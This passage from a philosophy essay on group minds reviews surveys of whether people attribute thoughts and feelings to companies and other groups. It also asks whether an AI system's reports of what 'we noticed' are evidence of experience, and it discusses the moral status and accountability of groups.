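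None of the links through machines comes close to passing such tests. The rats and mice could not describe their experiences, and the monkeys received nothing from one another's brains. In BrainNet, the Receivers learned to distrust one of the Senders, so they were treating the flashes as another person's opinion. The apparatus also could not have handled the test with "hot" and "dog", because at one bit per round a Sender would have needed about seven minutes to spell "dog".

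## Surveys of what people attribute to groups, and what follows for moral status

Block's argument against functionalism relied on readers finding the idea of a conscious nation absurd, and philosophers usually assumed that almost everyone would. In the 2000s, some philosophers began to test this assumption by asking people with no training in philosophy.

### What people accept about a company

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate ten sentences about an invented company, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences attributed thoughts to the company, such as an intention to release a new product in January, and five attributed experiences, such as great joy. Sytsma and Machery report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that the average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6 for the thoughts and from 2.1 to 4.7 for the experiences.

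In a further experiment, Knobe and Prinz tested the effect of the word "feeling". "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored 2.8. Likewise, describing the company as upset about a court ruling scored 5.3, but describing it as "feeling upset" scored 1.9. Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, and that they withhold it from companies because of what companies are made of.

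Knobe and Prinz also described a chair to which a sorceress had given a mind. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, people gave an average answer of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. People therefore don't seem to require a human body to attribute feelings to something. Knobe and Prinz suggest that people object more specifically to attributing feelings to agents made up of other agents, which would make Putnam's anti-nesting principle part of common sense.

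Sytsma and Machery propose a simpler explanation. A company cannot smile, laugh or wag its tail, so "Acme is experiencing great joy" may sound odd to someone who has no concept of phenomenal consciousness at all. They repeated the first experiment with 51 students in Pittsburgh and gave 22 others sentences about behaviour. Some of the results were:

| Sentence about Acme Corporation | Average rating |
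|---|---|
| It intends to release a new product this January | 6.5 |
| It believes its profit margin will soon increase | 5.8 |
| It is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | 4.0 |
| It is now experiencing great joy | 2.9 |
| It is feeling excruciating pain | 1.6 |
| It is building a new factory | 6.7 |
| It has insomnia | 2.0 |
| It is eating a burrito with hot sauce | 1.2 |

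People can find the burrito sentence strange without having a view about consciousness. Knobe and Prinz had tried to forestall this objection by describing a company that behaves as if depressed. When its cash runs low, one department warns the others, which stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes. Sytsma and Machery answer that people who read about Acme are unlikely to imagine this, and that even if they did, they might associate depression with something more concrete, such as how a depressed person looks and talks.

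Behaviour cannot explain everything, however. In Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, Knobe describes a study in which Bryce Huebner told people about a robot that acted exactly like a human being. They agreed that it believed triangles have three sides, but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted. This result doesn't support the anti-nesting explanation either, since the robot, like the enchanted chair, isn't made up of other agents. Other researchers found that people attribute thought, memory and planning to God, but not pleasure, pain or fear, and that they answer similarly about Google. Knobe admitted that no single theory yet explained all these results.

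### Context and culture

Some of the sentences that Knobe and Prinz compared differ in more than the word "feeling". "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" gives a reason for being upset, while "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" does not. To separate the two differences, Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, wrote four versions of each sentence:

| | Without context | With context |
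|---|---|---|
| With "feeling" | McDonalds is feeling upset | McDonalds is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling |
| Without "feeling" | McDonalds is upset | McDonalds is upset about the court's recent ruling |

Arico used matching sentences about twelve groups, including the F.B.I., a sorority and a battalion, and about twelve individuals. Context made the sentences about groups sound more natural but made no difference to those about individuals. The word "feeling" made no significant difference to either. With only about sixty participants, Arico could have missed a small effect, but the study should have detected gaps as large as those Knobe and Prinz found, which were more than three points on a seven-point scale.

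Arico favors the explanation that people attribute mental states to whatever they classify as an agent, relying on simple cues much as infants seem to. Groups do not usually provide those cues, but a setting such as winning the Super Bowl may. Arico allows that people might instead be using "feeling" more loosely in such settings.

A rating also doesn't show whether the person took the sentence to be about the group or its members. "The Giants felt proud after they won the Super Bowl" sounds natural if it means the players felt proud, and "The control room was nervous" sounds natural if it means the operators were nervous. Researchers could check by asking whether the Giants could be proud if none of the players was. Someone who said no would be attributing pride only to the players.

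Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, re-examine the evidence for what they call the discontinuity view. On this view, people will attribute thoughts to a company, a robot or a disembodied soul, but attribute feelings only to things with the right kind of body. Arico's earlier results are a problem for the view because mentioning a court ruling in the sentence did not give the groups any more of a body.

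What people attribute to groups also varies by culture. Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010), in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, compared people in the United States and Hong Kong. One of their sentences described the pop group Destiny's Child as feeling insecure after a poor performance. The difference between what people attributed to groups and to individuals was smaller in Hong Kong. Huebner and his colleagues conclude that the intuition that collectives have no subjective experience is partly culture-specific.

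According to Arico, the respondents in Hong Kong were students on courses taught in English, and they took the survey in English. They may therefore have differed from most people in Hong Kong, and some of the reported difference could reflect how they judged English sentences. Knobe has since argued, in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, that intuitions vary much less than early research of this kind suggested. His argument concerns philosophical intuitions in general, so this one could still vary somewhat.

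### What a survey can establish

These studies are good evidence about how people use words. Most of the respondents would probably accept "The control room knew that the station had failed", but many would hesitate over "The control room felt alarmed". The studies are also evidence of how firm the intuition is. If mentioning a court ruling is enough to weaken it, then not every theory of consciousness has to be consistent with it.

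These surveys cannot show whether the intuition is correct. If most people said that whales were fish, we would learn something about the word "fish" or about what people had been taught, but nothing about whales. Schwitzgebel goes further and distrusts common sense about minds altogether. *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* describes a more moderate position, that an intuition is unreliable if factors unrelated to the question produce it. The grammar of a sentence looks like such a factor. Culture is a less clear case, since people in one culture might have noticed something about groups that people in another had missed.

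The survey from Hong Kong weakens Block's case for putting the burden of proof on functionalists. If a conscious nation seems more absurd to Americans than to others, that burden is lighter. Huebner and his colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that merely appealing to the intuition gives no real insight into consciousness.

All these surveys asked about companies, teams and other organisations of people. People might react differently to a group that includes an AI system. Researchers could test this with two descriptions of the night of the pressure failure, one in which a human clerk writes the summary and one in which an AI system does. They could then ask separately what the room, the writer and the operators knew and felt. Without separate questions, someone who thought that the AI system had feelings might seem to be attributing them to the room.

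### When the system describes itself

Suppose the morning after the failure, the manager reads in the AI system's summary, "We noticed the drop in pressure at 02:10." This may seem better evidence than any survey of outsiders, because we normally find out what other people experience by asking them.

A report can be good evidence of functional awareness, but List does not treat reports as a sign of experience. In this case, a language model wrote the line. It learned from human texts, in which night-shift workers often say they noticed things, so it would probably use the same words about a room that felt nothing.

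Koch applied the likelihood ratio to indicators of consciousness, and it can be applied here too. Suppose the system would write "we noticed" on 95 of 100 such nights whether or not the room had experiences. The ratio is then 1, so the line doesn't change the odds that the room has experiences. The system could write a page about the room's dread and relief without changing those odds. Its developer could also train it never to write "we", and that would not be evidence against the room's having experiences.

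The same line can still be useful evidence of functional awareness, because we can check it. Suppose the manager compares nights when operators had opened the relevant reports with nights when they had not. If the system wrote "we noticed" on 90 per cent of the nights when the reports were opened and 30 per cent of the others, seeing the phrase would raise even odds that the operators had opened the reports to 3 to 1. If it wrote the phrase equally often on both, the phrase would be a habit of style. However, reading the line can make it true. An operator who reads "We noticed the drop in pressure" now knows about the drop, even if no one knew before.

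The system's training is a reason to doubt its reports of experience, even though children also learn to say "That hurts" from other people. A child who has learned the phrase uses it when something hurts, and other people can often see the cut or the fall. We also know that the child has a nervous system like our own. For the room, we would need a reason to think that the words depend on something the room experiences, and we have no independent way to tell when it is having an experience.

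One remedy would be to train a language model on text with every mention of experience removed. If the model still described experiences, imitation would be a less likely explanation. But the experiences might be the model's own rather than the room's. To link them to the room, researchers would have to show that the descriptions changed when the operators were disconnected from one another while the model kept receiving the same reports. Even then, the model might only have detected the disconnection.

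The ten operators could read the summary each morning and sign it, but each would be vouching only for what he or she noticed, even if the summary says "We noticed." Similarly, when a company says it is "deeply saddened," an employee writes the statement, some directors approve it, and any sadness behind it is presumably theirs.

### Whether a group has moral claims

List thinks it matters in practice whether groups have experiences. He and Philip Pettit had argued that we should hold group agents responsible for what they do, but should not give them the same rights as people. On this view, an oil company should answer for its spills, but any right it has must be justified by what that right does for individuals. The right to sign contracts is easy to justify this way, but the right to free speech is more controversial. In Citizens United, the US Supreme Court ruled that some free-speech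 rights extend to corporations.

List and Pettit define an agent in the same way for people and for groups. Critics objected that this doesn't explain why only people should matter for their own sake. List answers that an agent can have moral significance of its own only if it is capable of experience. Because group agents have little or no experience, they can have only derivative rights, which depend on the interests of individuals.

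This fills the gap, but it makes the moral conclusion depend on List's tentative argument that phi is low in groups. He also does not explain how much consciousness a group would need to matter morally, and a group with slight experiences might have weak moral claims.

Even a company with rich experiences would not automatically have a right to free speech. Rabbits probably have experiences, and we owe them concern for their suffering, but not political rights. If the control room could suffer, we would have a reason not to make it suffer, and we might have to ask whether replacing its software or dismissing half its staff destroyed a conscious subject. Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, argues that such consequences are evidence against group consciousness because they conflict with our ordinary ethical view of groups.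 This argument is weak because our ordinary view may itself rest on the assumption that groups feel nothing, in which case it cannot independently support that assumption.

### Whether a group can be accountable

Baddorf's main concern is blame. He describes the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand flight into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, which killed everyone on board. Someone had changed the autopilot's route, and nobody had told the pilot. Airlines usually passed on such changes by word of mouth, and no particular person had the job of doing so. According to Baddorf, investigators concluded that neither the staff on duty nor the people who had set up the system could be held responsible. One might want to say that the airline was to blame although no individual was.

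To decide whether this makes sense, Baddorf uses the philosopher David Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility:

- *Attributability.* It is appropriate to admire or disdain someone's character.
- *Answerability.* It is appropriate to be pleased or disappointed by someone's judgement.
- *Accountability.* It is appropriate to feel a certain kind of anger or gratitude towards someone because of how they regarded others.

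Baddorf accepts that groups can have the first two kinds of responsibility. The airline had a poor procedure, and we can criticise the airline, penalise it and demand a better procedure. But he denies that groups can be accountable. On Shoemaker's account, accountability involves a kind of anger that demands more than an apology and better behaviour. If a friend humiliates you, you also want your friend to feel something of what it was like for you. A group that cannot feel anything cannot do this, so it is not a proper target of such anger.

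Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued that a company can have an equivalent of guilt, a kind of internal disorder that makes it recognise a wrong, apologise sincerely and change its ways. Baddorf replies that the same effects can occur where nobody has done anything morally wrong. For example, a gym teacher might embarrass pupils into noticing their mistakes, apologising to their team and playing better. The company's equivalent of guilt lacks the feeling of guilt, which Baddorf thinks is what people want from a wrongdoer when they are angry.

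Baddorf is persuasive about anger between friends, but anger at a company may have a different aim. A family that has gone without water for a week may want the control room to admit its failure, pay compensation and repair the pumps, without wanting it to feel thirsty. Baddorf would say the family is holding the control room answerable. If so, much of what people want from a group does not require it to have experiences.

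Baddorf's formal argument also includes a theory that only a being capable of phenomenal consciousness has a mind, and that its unconscious states count as mental because of their connection with its conscious ones. On this view, a shared office calendar can be part of several people's memories, much as Otto's notebook may be part of his, without the office having a mind. Baddorf presents the theory partly as an account of what we ordinarily mean by "mind", so the surveys are directly relevant. People readily say that a company believes, wants and intends things, but deny that it feels anything. Baddorf can reply that a company's beliefs are derivative, like the meaning of a written sentence, but respondents weren't asked whether they meant that. His argument about anger doesn't depend on the theory, only on the premise that groups feel nothing.

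Surveys may also be more informative about responsibility than about consciousness, because a theory of responsibility has to explain, among other things, how people hold one another responsible. *The Group Knobe Effect* (Michael and Szigeti, 2018) presents evidence that people intuitively attribute agency and responsibility to groups. To test Baddorf's view, researchers would have to ask about his three kinds of responsibility separately. Waytz and Young (2011) point out that attributing a mind to a group can influence how much responsibility people assign to the group and to its members. For example, a manager who says that "the control room" ignored a warning may make it harder to ask which operator ignored it.

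In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, Kramer accepts Baddorf's argument except for the premise that groups cannot be conscious. He objects that Baddorf supports this premise mainly with intuitions, and concludes that anyone who wants groups to be fully responsible must show that there is something it is like to be a group. This gives philosophers a motive to defend group consciousness, but no evidence that groups are conscious.

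Kramer adds in a note that a group with only slight consciousness might not be a suitable target for blame. His account of group experience suggests a further difficulty. If a group experiences only what its task requires, a conscious control room might perceive pressures and leaks but be unable to feel any of what the family without water went through. On Baddorf's account, the control room would then be conscious but not accountable.
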